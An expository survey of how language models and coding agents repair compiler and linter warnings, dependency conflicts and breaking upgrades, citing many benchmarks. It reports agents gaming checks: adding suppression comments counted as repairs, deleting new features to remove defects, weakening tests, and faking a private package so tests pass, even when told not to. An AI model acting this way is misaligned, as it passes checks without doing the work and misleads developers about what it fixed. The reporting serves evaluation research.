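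*Generative Compilation* (2026) describes a way to give compiler feedback earlier, by checking partial code while the model is still writing and restarting when an error appears. In tests with seven recent models on Rust, a language with a strict compiler, this method left fewer compiler errors than giving feedback after the code was finished, and the programs also worked better.

### A warning chosen for repair

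You et al. worked on one type of compiler warning in the SAP HANA database. The warning appears when code puts a number into a variable that may be too small for it, such as a 64-bit number into a 32-bit variable. If the number can be too large, the code needs a range check, which takes time whenever the line runs. Otherwise, an explicit conversion is enough.

The system looks up the types involved and asks GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) 13 times whether a range check is necessary. It takes the majority answer, writes the patch and reruns the diagnostics. It produced 110 patches for 135 warnings, and the project's developers accepted 102 of them (92.73 percent) in code review. Of the 110, 67 added instructions to the program, compared with 59 for the developers' own best solutions.

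The acceptance rate partly reflects the choice of warning. The most common compiler warning in SAP HANA, at 39 percent of the total, concerns functions that the project has marked as outdated. The main data-loss warning makes up 30 percent. The compiler gives a line number for both, but You et al. left out the first because replacing an outdated function often requires changes to the program's architecture. They also excluded code that macros generate, because their tools couldn't supply accurate context for it.

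### The same defects with and without a diagnostic

None of these studies shows how often the models would have repaired the same faults without a diagnostic. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, comes close to testing this with models current in November 2026. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests (proposed changes) to ten open-source projects. Many of the defects broke rules that a project follows but its code doesn't state. For example, one defect made the data storage code import from the web server code, and another left out the required test for a new command.

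Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked on each pull request five times with each of three models. In one condition, the agent had to review the change and fix any problems. In the other, it received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. The findings gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair but no patch. Wynter counted a run as repaired if all the defects were gone, the code still built and the new feature was still there.

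The findings raised the share of repaired runs from 26 to 54 percent for Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, from 46 to 70 percent for Sonnet 5.5, and from 45 to 85 percent for Fable 5.1, the largest. Without the findings, the largest model did no better than the medium one. This fits Muna and colleagues' view that the signal matters more than the model's strength, although the largest model also gained the most from the findings.

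The comparison has weaknesses. Wynter's company sells the checker, and the two conditions differ in instructions and number of attempts, not only in findings. The findings also include the rule, which may have helped more than the location. Agents without findings removed the defect and kept all of the new feature's files in 44 of 45 runs on the three pull requests with a defect visible in the code itself, such as a renamed function that other code still calls by its old name. They did so in 37 of 135 runs on the pull requests that broke an architecture rule.

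Most projects have no tool that would report such violations. Without project-specific rules, nine free analyzers, including SonarQube, together found 8 of the 31 defects. Someone has to write a rule into a checker before the loop can start.

### False alarms

CodeCureAgent classified 304 of its 1,000 warnings as false alarms and suppressed them. One flagged a private field in a Java class because no visible code used it. The class relied on Lombok, a library that generates code when the project builds, and the generated code used the field. Deleting the field, as SonarQube's documentation advises in such cases, would have broken the program. A later version of SonarQube recognizes this case.

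The agent also suppressed warnings about real faults. In the manual check, 19 of the 100 warnings it had called false alarms were genuine. The three approval checks can't catch this mistake, because a suppression comment removes the warning without affecting the build or the tests. All but one of the 304 suppressions passed, so the 96.8 percent success rate includes 303 cases in which the agent didn't repair anything. Perhaps a fifth of those left a real fault in the code.

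Sorting the alarms still saves developers a lot of time. Based on interviews and data, *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* estimates that one false alarm in industry takes a developer 10 to 20 minutes. The techniques that combine a model with static analysis removed 94 to 98 percent of false alarms, for no more than 12 cents per alarm.

Agents without a diagnostic can also raise false alarms. Wynter included five pull requests with no defect. Agents told to review them and fix any problems, without a diagnostic, left the code unchanged in only 9 of 75 runs. Agents with the checker, which reported nothing to fix, left it unchanged in all 75 of their runs.

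### Faults that extend beyond the reported line

SonarQube's rule S1104 warns about public fields, which any other part of a program can read or change directly. In gerrit-rest-java-client, it flagged a field called `_number`. The documentation suggests either making the field private and adding methods to read and set it, or leaving it public and forbidding changes to its value. The second repair works only if the value never changes, and the reported line doesn't show whether it does.

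CodeCureAgent searched the project for uses of the field, found that other files accessed it directly and chose the first repair. It then had to replace each direct use, including those in a test. The new methods also had to follow SonarQube's naming rule, since a name like `get_number` would have caused another warning. The agent kept `_number` as the field's label in the data the program exchanges, so that other software would still recognize it.

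Only 27 of the 968 plausible edits touched more than one file. The agent attempted 36 such edits, so 75 percent of them were plausible, compared with 99.4 percent of single-line edits. However, more than half of the single-line edits were suppression comments. Only a third of the warnings that the agent treated as genuine needed a one-line edit.

Compilers can also report an error on the wrong line. *Mitigating Implicit Inconsistencies in Patch Porting* (2026) deals with moving a fix from one version of a program to another. Its system has the model rewrite the whole function rather than fill in the reported line, because the right edit may be elsewhere.

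Five of the eight patches that SAP HANA's developers rejected were technically correct, but the reviewers preferred a broader change, such as changing the type of a function's argument. (In the other three, the data loss was intentional.) The patches would have passed any automatic check.

An incomplete error report can lead to a worse repair than no report. One of Wynter's pull requests changed a function in a way that broke four existing calls to it, and the checker reported only one. In four of its five runs, Haiku 4.5 fixed only that call. Without the checker, it repaired all four calls every time. The two larger models avoided the problem by changing the function itself.

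### Edits that silence the tool

An explicit conversion removes a data-loss warning whether or not the number fits in the new type. The edit is a repair only if someone has worked out the possible range of values, so You and colleagues spent most of their effort on working that out. Several other edits can also remove a warning without fixing the problem.

The most obvious way to clear an error without fixing it is to add a suppression comment. *AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents to add type checking to two old JavaScript codebases with 81,000 lines. The agents cleared all 633 type errors in 20 minutes for $25, work that had taken an experienced developer a full day, but they added about 409 suppression comments. If each comment covers one error, almost two-thirds of the errors are still in the code.

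Pohle counts 383 of these comments as necessary, because some errors can't be removed without changing what the program does, and the system was designed to prevent such changes. Comments on real bugs mark them for a person to review, which is more honest than suppressing them silently. The other 26 were avoidable. In some cases, an agent had silenced an error in several places that used a value instead of fixing the one place where the error began.

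TypeScript adds types to JavaScript, and its `any` type turns off type checking for a value. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 type-related pull requests by coding agents with 269 by people. The agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per pull request, compared with 0.24 for people.

Lee and colleagues conclude that agents put compiling ahead of sound types. That may be true, but the averages don't show why an agent used `any`. They are also calculated per pull request, so the agents' average would be higher if agents made larger changes. A few pull requests with very many uses of `any` may also account for much of the agents' average.

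Training can encourage such edits. At first, ByteDance had no human repairs to train its model on, so it rewarded patches that compiled and passed the linter. Li and colleagues write that a model trained this way tends to make edits that pass these checks rather than correct ones. They later added about 4,000 examples from developers' feedback, but they don't report how often the model made such edits.

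Wynter did count one form of false repair, in which the agent deletes a file that the pull request had just added, removing the new feature along with the defect. CodeAssure can warn the agent when such a file disappears, and Wynter ran the experiment with and without this warning. The table gives the share of runs repaired and the number of runs, out of 125, in which the agent removed the feature.

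| Model | No findings | Findings only | Findings and deletion warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 26%, 13 removals | 54%, 19 removals | 69%, 7 removals |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 46%, 31 removals | 70%, 29 removals | 90%, 2 removals |
| Fable 5.1 | 45%, 44 removals | 85%, 17 removals | 93%, 0 removals |

Fable 5.1, the strongest model, removed the feature most often when it worked alone, in 35 percent of its runs. Checking only whether the defect was gone would have put its success rate at 80 percent instead of 45. Findings without the deletion warning didn't reliably reduce removals, which rose for Haiku 4.5 and hardly changed for Sonnet 5.5.

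Even the deletion warning misses some cases, because it checks only for missing or emptied files. In two Python pull requests, the code that checked incoming data broke a rule about which parts of the project may import from each other. Some agents deleted that code and kept the file, instead of moving the code elsewhere. Across all conditions, Wynter found 21 such edits among 202 Python repairs that had passed the first round of scoring.

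## Dependency conflicts and missing packages

A package conflict message lists two or more requirements that are each valid alone but cannot all be met together, whereas a linter's message points to one line.

### Choosing versions is a search

A resolver searches for package versions that satisfy every constraint, and each version it picks can add new constraints. If the newest release of one package conflicts with another package, the resolver has to go back and try an older release.

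The number of possible version combinations grows quickly with the number of packages. Ten packages with 20 versions each have 20^10 combinations, or about 10 trillion, and testing one per second would take more than 300,000 years. Resolvers avoid this by ruling out many combinations at once. When a resolver finds that two particular versions clash, it can discard all 25.6 billion combinations that contain both.

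Finding a set of compatible package versions is, in general, an NP-complete problem. Checking a proposed set is quick, but nobody knows a method that finds a valid one quickly in every case. *Solving package dependencies* (2008) states the theorem for Linux packages, and *Package Managers à la Carte* (2026) proves it for a general model of package managers.

The 2026 proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each with three alternatives, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The proof turns each variable into a package with two versions, "true" and "false". Each condition becomes a package with three versions, one per alternative, each of which depends on the matching version of a variable's package. The project requires every condition package, and only one version of any package may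 be installed. A valid installation exists exactly when some choice of values satisfies all the conditions, so a resolver that was fast in every case would also solve 3-SAT fast.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and real projects are rarely that bad. *SMTpip* (2026) compares pip with a tool that passes the constraints to a general-purpose logic solver. The test set, HG2.9K, contains 2,891 short Python programs shared on GitHub. Both tools found versions for 1,668 of them, pip in 3,185 seconds and the solver in 434. Since the faster search solved no more cases, pip's search was probably not the reason it failed on the rest.

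Some package managers can fail to find a valid set of versions when one exists, according to *Dependency Solving Is Still Hard, but We Are Getting Better at It* (Abate, 2020). pip can also try many versions and fail without making clear whether it ran out of options or the constraints contradict each other. The solver in *SMTpip* reports a contradiction explicitly, so a person or a model attempting a repair knows that no choice of versions will work and somebody has to change a constraint.

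Ordinary software already does most of the searching for compatible versions, so the NP-completeness of dependency resolution explains little of the models' trouble. Their harder job is to decide which constraint to change.

### A small conflict

Suppose a Python project's manifest asks for package A at version 2.0 and package B at version 1.4. A 2.0 needs package C at version 3 or later, and B 1.4 needs C below version 3. A Python environment normally holds only one version of C, so pip stops and prints both requirements. (npm, the package manager for JavaScript, would usually install two copies of C.)

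The log doesn't show which side should give way, and the project has several options:

| Repair | It works if | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use an older A | an older release accepts C 2 | The project loses newer features and fixes, and may need code edits |
| Use a newer B | a newer release accepts C 3 | Calls to B may need rewriting |
| Override B's limit and install C 3 | B happens to work with C 3 | B may crash later, in code that the tests don't reach |
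| Replace B | another package does the same job | Somebody has to rewrite every use of B |
| Keep a private copy of B and change it | the licence allows it | The team has to maintain the copy |
| Run B in its own environment | A and B can work as separate programs | There are two environments to build, and data has to pass between them |

A resolver could find either of the first two repairs if someone removed the exact versions from the manifest, because the package registry lists the releases and their dependencies. But it might select a release of A that is several years old. The installation would succeed even if the project's code did not work with that release or the team would not accept it.

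In *Breaking the Dependency Chaos*, Chowdhury, Banik and Shamim (2026) describe a real conflict between two packages. The web framework flask 2.0 needs werkzeug 2.0 or later, but a model that guesses each version separately may pair it with werkzeug 0.16. They found that one model-led repair system then ignored pip's hint, "requires werkzeug>=2.0", and guessed again. It also changed one package at a time, which can't fix a conflict where several have to change together.

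### Working out which packages code needs

Studies of how language models handle dependencies cover three easily confused tasks: inferring which packages existing code needs, repairing a manifest that no longer works, and specifying an environment that other people can rebuild.

*DI-BENCH* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could infer the dependencies of 581 projects in Python, Rust, C# and JavaScript. It deleted each project's dependency lists, asked models to fill them in, and counted an answer as correct only if all of the project's own CI tests passed. On the 387 projects small enough to fit in one prompt, the best scores were 54 percent for JavaScript, 48 percent for Python (by DeepSeek V3), 39 percent for Rust and 31 percent for C#.

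The team sorted GPT-4o's failures on Python by cause. In 30 percent of them, the model left out a package that the tests needed. In another 23 percent, it asked for a package that didn't exist. In one case, it listed `sqlite3`, which comes with Python rather than as a separate package. Package versions that couldn't be installed caused 18 percent of the failures, and versions that installed but were incompatible with the code caused 14 percent.

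Experienced developers got 77.5 percent of a sample of 40 Python projects working, while GPT-4o got 47.5 percent working. The comparison favours the developers because they could search documentation, run the code and correct their dependency lists for up to 20 minutes per project, whereas the models had one attempt and no tools. Zhang and colleagues deliberately excluded agents, so the 48 percent measures what models from 2024 and early 2025 could recall and deduce from reading.

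Later systems install packages, run the tests and try again. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) reviews results on 100 Python projects, where the agent system SetupX reached 92 percent and Claude Code 73 percent. These figures make the 48 percent a poor guide to current agents, even though they come from different projects, use a different check and cover setting up the whole project.

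### Guessing versions or solving for them

The programs in HG2.9K date from 2011 to 2019 and have no list of packages, so a system has to infer the packages and their versions. *The Last Dependency Crusade* (2025) introduced PLLM, the model-led system that Chowdhury and colleagues criticize. PLLM prompts a model for a set of packages, runs the program, and gives the model the error to revise the set.

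Chowdhury and colleagues' own system, SMT-LLM, leaves much less to the model. It reads the imports by parsing the code and looks up the packages on PyPI. A logic solver then takes less than a second to choose versions that fit the declared constraints. If the program fails in a container, the system turns the error into another constraint and solves again. The model answers narrow questions, such as what an old release of a package depends on when PyPI doesn't list its dependencies.

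Using Gemma 2, a small open model with 9 billion parameters, SMT-LLM got 83.6 percent of the programs to run, compared with 54.8 percent for PLLM. SMT-LLM called the model about twice per program, while PLLM called it about 25 times. Almost half of the programs that SMT-LLM got to run required no model calls.

The system in *Escaping Python Dependency Hell* (Poweska, Oyanguren and colleagues, 2026) relied on the model even less. It first tried package lists that earlier systems had found to work for the same programs. This fixed 1,495 programs, and the model fixed 5 of the remaining 1,396, which were harder than average because the earlier systems had mostly failed on them. Reusing package lists already known to work for the benchmark's programs shows little about how the system would do on a new program.

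The two papers also disagree about PLLM, which scores 40.4 percent in Poweska and colleagues' count. Poweska and colleagues list 228 of its runs as unsuccessful despite their being labelled "OtherPass" and "DjangoPass". Counting those runs as successes would raise the score to 48.3 percent and close about half the gap with Chowdhury and colleagues' figure. SMT-LLM also labels some programs "OtherPass" without running them, because they import only modules built into an application such as Sublime Text. If those count as fixed, the 83.6 percent figure is somewhat high.

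### Repairing a broken manifest

Macho, Stengg and Pinzger, in *Agent-based Dependency-related Build Repair*, tested repair on eight open-source Java projects built with Maven. For each failure, they removed one package from a project's manifest and prevented other packages from bringing it in. The model received the error and the list of remaining packages, and could reply only with commands to add, remove or update a package, or with a question about which packages or versions exist. A program looked up the answers in Maven Central, the public registry for Java packages, applied the changes and rebuilt the project, for up to ten rounds.

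The open model gpt-oss-120b repaired 77 percent of the failures when given the full error log, and 83 percent when a parser first reduced the log to the relevant details. Successful repairs took about 1.3 rounds on average. In one case the model called a package `sauce-rest`, and the registry lookup showed that the real name was `saucerest`.

The 290 runs covered only 29 different failures, ten runs each, so the rates are less certain than they would be with 290 different failures. Ten of the 17 extra repairs from the shorter log came from one project, zulip-client, which had two failures. One of the two smaller models, qwen3-coder with 30 billion parameters, did worse with the shorter log, dropping from 68 to 49 percent.

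These rates are far above the 7 percent that GPT-5-mini achieved on dependency failures in CI-Repair-Bench, but the task is much easier. Each failure has a one-line repair in a file identified in advance. The compiler error also includes the name of the missing Java package or class, which often resembles the name in the registry. A deleted dependency is therefore more like a localized tool-enforced failure than like the conflict over C. The build also skipped the tests, so a version that compiled but behaved differently would have passed.

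### Stating an environment that others can rebuild

An agent may get its own code to run and still write a dependency manifest that fails on someone else's machine. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) gave 50 programming tasks to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini Code Assist. Each agent did each task in Python, Java, JavaScript and C++, and had to list every package, including transitive dependencies, with exact versions. They ran each project in a container with little more than the language's own tools. If a project failed, they pasted the error into the conversation, up to ten times.

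First-attempt success rates ranged from 18 percent (Claude Code in Java) to 96 percent (Claude Code in JavaScript). After repairs, every combination of agent and language reached at least 94 percent. In C++, 28 of Claude Code's 32 first failures came from assuming that a system library such as OpenSSL was already installed, and it eventually repaired all of them. Models can evidently fix many missing-package errors once the errors appear on a clean machine.

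The agents seldom chose the same packages. Vangala and Malik measured agreement as the number of packages on both lists divided by the number on either list. The lowest average was 7 percent, between Codex and Gemini in JavaScript. Even in Python, where the agents agreed most, no pair reached 50 percent. They also ran Claude Code three times on every task, and it never produced three identical lists.

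Two programs can do the same job with different libraries, so low agreement between their manifests isn't necessarily a fault. But a security review of one version won't carry over to the next. A better test of a manifest is whether it matches what the program loads when it runs. In JavaScript, about 49 percent of the packages in the first manifests never loaded, and about 62 percent of the packages that did load were missing from the manifest.

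Many of the missing packages were transitive dependencies, which the prompt had asked for but JavaScript projects normally leave to the lockfile. Unused packages are harder to justify. Claude Code added outside packages about 92 percent of the time on tasks that the language's standard library could handle. In Python, Java and C++, projects with longer package lists were more likely to fail at the first attempt, although harder tasks may need longer lists.

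The study's abstract also says that newer agents show no meaningful improvement, but the experiments don't test this because they include only one version of each agent. An earlier study from the same group, *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025), rebuilt 300 generated projects on clean machines. The later paper doesn't compare the two sets of agents, so it remains unclear whether newer agents write better manifests.

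### Invented package names

Models sometimes specify packages that don't exist. The installer usually stops with an error, but an attacker can register the invented name and publish malware under it. This is known as slopsquatting.

In April 2026, five models wrote almost 200,000 answers to Python and JavaScript prompts for *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). Between 3.6 percent (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0 percent (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned didn't exist. The lowest rate is almost the same as the lowest in a 2024 study that used the same prompts. Every model invented more package names in Python than in JavaScript.

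Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.6 to 6.1 percent for invented packages. Most of the correction came from correct code that had been counted as wrong. A Python import can have a different name from its package (for example, `sklearn` comes from scikit-learn), and the earlier count treated some of these imports as invented. The new version also checks every name against the live registries.

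Small models invent packages much more often. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 39 percent of the packages it mentioned across four languages. In Python it invented 36 percent, compared with 13 percent for a version with 6.7 billion parameters.

Attackers can exploit invented package names because different models often invent the same ones. All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names. Of 2,282 invented names, only 25 appeared in a registry within about six months, and at least one of those packages carried malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that had already carried malware, which the registries later removed.

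Invented package names explain only a small part of the failures in DI-BENCH. Removing them from GPT-4o's dependency lists raised its Python score from 41.8 to 43.8 percent and left its JavaScript score unchanged. Churilov didn't test agents that can look up packages, which should invent fewer names.

An agent that checks only whether a package name exists on PyPI can still install the wrong package. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small local models already belong to packages there, mostly low-quality squats or lookalikes.

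### What a live registry can supply

A model learns about package versions from its training text, including documentation, old manifests and forum posts. That text can't show which versions have been released, or which packages have been removed from the registry, since it was collected.

Models also misapply the rules for comparing versions, which don't change with each release. *SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) tested six models on 240 yes-or-no questions about whether a version satisfies a constraint. Scores ranged from 80 percent for GPT-4o to 91 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and always answering "no" would have scored 57 percent. The models were nearly perfect on simple constraints and lost most of their points on a few unusual rules. In Cargo, Rust's package manager, `>1` means version 2.0.0 or later, so 1.0.5 doesn't qualify. All six models scored only about 60 percent on questions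 about that kind of rule.

Chen and Liu chose difficult questions, so error rates should be lower in everyday use. When the models could call a tool that runs the official version check, they scored 99 to 100 percent, so an agent has no good reason to do the check without the tool.

Exact version data helps with inference too. Zhang and colleagues kept the packages that GPT-4o had named but corrected their version data. The share of working projects rose from 43 to 55 percent in Python and from 11 to 39 percent in Rust. The remaining Python projects still failed because correcting versions doesn't add packages that the model left out.

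Registries also have gaps. Many packages from before 2015 don't declare their dependencies on PyPI. SMT-LLM asks the model to supply the missing dependencies, and its solver drops the model's answers if they make the problem unsolvable. The registry also shows what is available now, but an old program may need a release that has since disappeared or no longer compiles. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute 70 of SMT-LLM's 474 failures to such changes.

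Another 276 failures involved missing modules. Many of these modules had never been on PyPI, so no choice of package version could supply them. Some belonged to applications such as Maya, a 3D program, and others were files from the larger project that the failing program came from.

The version limits a package declares can be wrong. Package B's limit on its dependency C may be an untested precaution, or B may declare no limit and then crash when C changes. The package registry doesn't show which functions a new release removed, and finding the calls that need changing is a code repair task.

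Matter built projects that depend on a private package the agent had no legitimate way to obtain, so the right answer was to report that setup was impossible. With SetupX and the model Qwen3.5 Plus, the agent got the tests to pass by faking the package in all 16 runs where the prompt didn't forbid it, and in 15 of the 24 runs where it did.

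## Code changes forced by a new version of a dependency

Even when a resolver finds versions that install together, the project's code may call something that a new version has removed or changed. Someone then has to edit code that worked before the upgrade.

When a package has a new release, bots such as Dependabot and Renovate change the version number in the manifest and open a pull request. A maintainer can merge it if CI passes, but if CI fails, someone still has to adapt the code. Several research groups have tested whether language models can do that.

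### How an upgrade breaks working code

A package's API (application programming interface) is the set of functions, classes and types it offers to other programs, and an upgrade can remove part of it. Version 1.4.0 of datafaker, a Java library that invents test data, removed a `between` method that accepted two `Date` values, though it offers a method of the same name for `Timestamp` values. *Breaking-Good* (Reyes, Baudry and Monperrus, 2024) shows the resulting error in the project flink-faker, where the compiler reported at line 45 of one file that a `Date` cannot be converted to a `Timestamp`.

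An error caused by a new version of a dependency looks much like the localized errors that models repair well. However, the error message doesn't list the methods in the new version, so the model must either have learned them in training or look them up in the package.

A dependency update can also remove a package that a project uses but never declared. Java lets a program call its transitive dependencies directly, although this is bad practice. The project docker-adapter used a package called cactoos, which it had only because another package needed it. When a new version of that other package dropped cactoos, docker-adapter stopped compiling.

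Some upgrades require a newer version of the language. Version 6 of Spring, a widely used Java framework, needs Java 17. One project in *Breaking-Good* was building with Java 11, and after the upgrade the compiler reported that a Spring file had "wrong version 61.0, should be 55.0". These are the internal numbers for Java 17 and Java 11. The message pointed to a line in the project's source code, but no edit to that line would help. The repair is to change the Java version in three workflow files.

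Changes in a function's behavior are harder to trace. *Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat plugin for coffee-shop polls that called `sample`, a function in the JavaScript library lodash, with a count of 3 to get three random items. After an upgrade, `sample` ignored the count and returned one item, and the old behavior had moved to a new function, `sampleSize`. JavaScript doesn't check the number of arguments, so the call still ran. The plugin then stored an empty list of venues, and six tests failed with messages that mentioned only the test file.

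Without those tests, nothing would have failed until someone used the plugin. *BreakGuard* (2026) tries to catch such failures earlier with tests written by a language model, which should pass before a harmful upgrade and fail after it. According to *VulnBump* (2026), such tests detected at best 30.3 percent of the breaking upgrades, and almost all the detected failures were crashes rather than changed results.

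### The causes in 571 Java upgrades

Reyes, Gamage and colleagues (2024) collected 571 dependency upgrades from 153 Java projects in *BUMP*. Each upgrade changes one version number in the manifest and breaks the build. The team stored every project before and after the change in containers, so other researchers can reproduce the failures.

Compilation failed in 243 of the upgrades (43 percent) and tests failed in 188 (33 percent). Another 121 broke a rule that the project sets for its own dependencies, for example that two packages must agree on the version of a third. The remaining 19 failed because of a lockfile or a version that the package manager couldn't find. So roughly a quarter of the failures came from choosing and recording versions, and in those cases the code may have been fine.

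In 316 of the 571 upgrades, the one-line change altered more than one package, because the new version brought in different versions of its own dependencies.

*Breaking-Good* sorts the 243 compilation failures by cause:

| Cause | Upgrades | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the upgraded package | 116 | 48% |
| Newer Java version required | 78 | 32% |
| Change in a transitive dependency | 38 | 16% |
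| Project treats warnings as errors | 8 | 3% |

The paper's written summary gives 33 percent for transitive dependencies and 17 percent for Java versions, which reverses the order in its table. A later study from the same group also reports 78 Java-version failures, so the table is probably right.

If the table is right, a language model can't fix about a third of these compilation failures by editing the source code, even though the compiler reports each one at a line of that code.

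### Early repairs of compilation errors

The later study, *Byam* (Reyes, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025), tested repair on 103 of the 243 compilation failures. It left out the 78 Java-version failures, the eight caused by warnings and the cases where package versions conflicted, because a model that edits only Java code couldn't fix them.

The Byam system prompts a model to rewrite each file that has errors. The simplest prompt contains the file and the compiler's messages. Fuller prompts add the failing line, a list of the relevant API changes between the two versions, and an instruction to reason step by step. Byam then rebuilds the project and runs its tests.

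o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025, performed best, repairing 28 of the 103 builds (27 percent) with the fullest request and 24 with the simplest. The choice of model made a larger difference than the choice of request, since the other four models repaired between 11 and 19 builds with the fullest request.

In one repaired project, a library had removed the no-argument version of a method. The compiler listed the remaining versions, and o3-mini chose one that requires a file location and passed it the current folder.

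Many failed attempts still fixed most of the errors. In the 75 builds that o3-mini didn't repair, it removed 741 of 955 compiler errors (78 percent). Most upgrades in the set cause only a few errors, but one caused 91 in the ChangeSkin project. Byam fixed 86 of them, and the build still failed. Because a build counts as repaired only when it has no errors left, the repair rate makes upgrades look harder than their individual errors are. The same is true of CI runs with several faults.

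In another project, pay-adminusers, a model removed the compiler error by replacing a specific logging class with a more general one. The code compiled, but a test then showed that the program never called the method that should record its log messages.

### DepBench: 203 upgrades in five ecosystems

Byam handles only Java compiler errors and makes one attempt. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Update from Hell*, tested full agents on a wider set of failures. Their benchmark, DepBench, was first published in August 2026 and has 203 tasks: 68 from JavaScript's npm and yarn, 65 from Java's Maven, 40 from Go, 20 from Rust's Cargo and 10 from Python.

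The team started with 4,660 pull requests that a bot had opened, that a person had then edited and that the project had merged. These are harder than typical upgrades, because the bot's version change alone was usually not enough. The team split each pull request into changes to the manifest and lockfile, the developers' repair, and changes to the tests. They kept a task only if the project gave the right result in four states:

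| Package version | Code | Tests | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Original | Original | Pass |
| New | Original | Updated | Fail |
| New | Repaired | Updated | Pass |
| Old | Repaired | Updated | Fail |

The first state shows that the project worked before the upgrade. The second and third show that the upgrade causes a failure and that the developers' repair removes it. The fourth rules out tasks in which an agent could pass the updated tests without upgrading anything.

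Luo and colleagues give an agent the original project and an instruction to upgrade the dependency, but withhold the developers' repair and the updated tests. The agent has an hour to change the version, edit the code and run anything. It can read the package's documentation online, but they block the project's own pages, where it could find the answer.

They ran ten pairings of model and harness once on every task:

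| Model | Copilot CLI | Codex | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 (49.3%) | 99 (48.8%) | 81 (39.9%) | 70 (34.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88 (43.3%) | not run | 79 (38.9%) | 84 (41.4%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57 (28.1%) | not run | 53 (26.1%) | 57 (28.1%) |

The 95 percent interval for the best score is about 42 to 56 percent, so Copilot CLI's one-task lead over Codex is too small to show a real difference. Of the 203 tasks, 138 (68 percent) were solved by at least one pairing, so many failures depended on the particular agent or run. No pairing solved the other 65.

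Changing only the harness moved GPT-5.5's score by 30 tasks, or 14.8 percentage points, compared with nine tasks for Claude Opus 4.8 and four for Gemini. GPT-5.5 beat Opus by 12 tasks in Copilot CLI but lost to it by 14 in Claude Code, which Anthropic builds for its own models. Testing with a single harness could therefore have ranked either model ahead of the other.

These scores aren't comparable with GPT-5-mini's 6.8 percent on dependency failures in CI-Repair-Bench. The DepBench models are newer and larger, they can run commands and try again, and their instructions specify that the task is an upgrade.

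Some failures have little to do with adapting code. With GPT-5.5, 38 of Claude Code's 133 failed runs had trouble installing or building the project, compared with 9 of Copilot CLI's 103. OpenCode ran out of time in 36 of its 122 failures.

The best pairing solved 38 of the 65 Java tasks, half of the Go tasks, 9 of the 20 in Rust and 27 of the 68 in JavaScript. Java might have done best because its compiler catches changed calls before the code runs. Rust has a stricter compiler and did worse, but 20 tasks are too few to be conclusive.

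Success seems to depend more on what the hidden tests check. The best pairing solved 42 percent of the 156 tasks whose tests check the program's behavior with the new package, and 72 percent of the other 47, where only test data or setup files changed.

### Why the agents failed

Luo and colleagues had Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol each label all 1,262 failed runs, and used GPT-6 Astra to settle disagreements. A run could receive several labels.

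| Label | Failed runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete migration | 460 | 36.5% |
| Wrong behavior after the upgrade | 397 | 31.5% |
| Wrong cause | 361 | 28.6% |
| Install or build failure | 215 | 17.0% |
| Ran out of time | 187 | 14.8% |
| No upgrade attempted | 154 | 12.2% |
| Crash of the agent or a service | 74 | 5.9% |
| Weakened tests | 71 | 5.6% |

The two labelling models agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also had access to the developers' own patch when they judged a run, which may have led them to call a different but workable repair incomplete. The order of the top three labels is therefore uncertain, but those labels together cover far more runs than the install and timeout problems.

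Weak pairings of model and agent often fail without really upgrading the dependency. When strong pairings fail, they have almost always changed the version and then made mistakes in the code. Gemini in OpenCode made no real upgrade in 70 of its 150 failed runs, compared with one of 103 for GPT-5.5 in Copilot CLI.

### A number type that changed halfway

The project renoglaab uses a Go package to communicate with GitLab, a site for hosting code. The new version of the package changed the identifiers of merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests) and pipelines from `int` to `int64`. Both types hold whole numbers, but Go code can't mix them without an explicit conversion.

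The developers used `int64` identifiers throughout the project, from the wrapper around the GitLab package to the helper that lists merge requests. Codex and Copilot CLI, both with GPT-5.5, changed the wrapper but left the helper converting the identifiers back to `int`. The hidden test failed because the helper returned a list of `int` values instead of `int64` values.

Luo and colleagues present this as a repair that stopped too early. Code with the conversion compiles, so the compiler would not have exposed the problem. Only a search for every place that handles the identifiers would have found the helper.

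The agents' helper is defensible, though, because the package's migration guide, which the paper quotes, allows users either to switch to `int64` or to convert the value to `int`. The helper does the second. It may be untidy, and it could lose large values on a machine with a smaller `int`. It fails the test because the developers switched to `int64`, and the agents couldn't see the test. Some of the 460 incomplete migrations could be disagreements like this one, which would make 49.3 percent a slight underestimate.

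### An overflow that agents preserved

ArcadeDB, a database, runs queries in Gremlin, a query language from the Apache TinkerPop project. In the old version of TinkerPop, a query that added one to the largest 64-bit integer wrapped around to a negative number, and an ArcadeDB test expected this result. TinkerPop 3.8.0 raises an overflow error instead, and its upgrade guide lists the change.

In this task, Codex and Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5 both edited ArcadeDB's own copy of a TinkerPop class to restore the old result. The hidden test requires the error, so both repairs failed.

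The agents' starting copy of the project still contained the old test, which would fail after the upgrade. The quickest way to make it pass is to restore the old arithmetic, and an agent that treats existing tests as the definition of correct behavior will do that. To avoid this mistake, the agent has to recognize that the package's change in behavior was deliberate and that the test is out of date.

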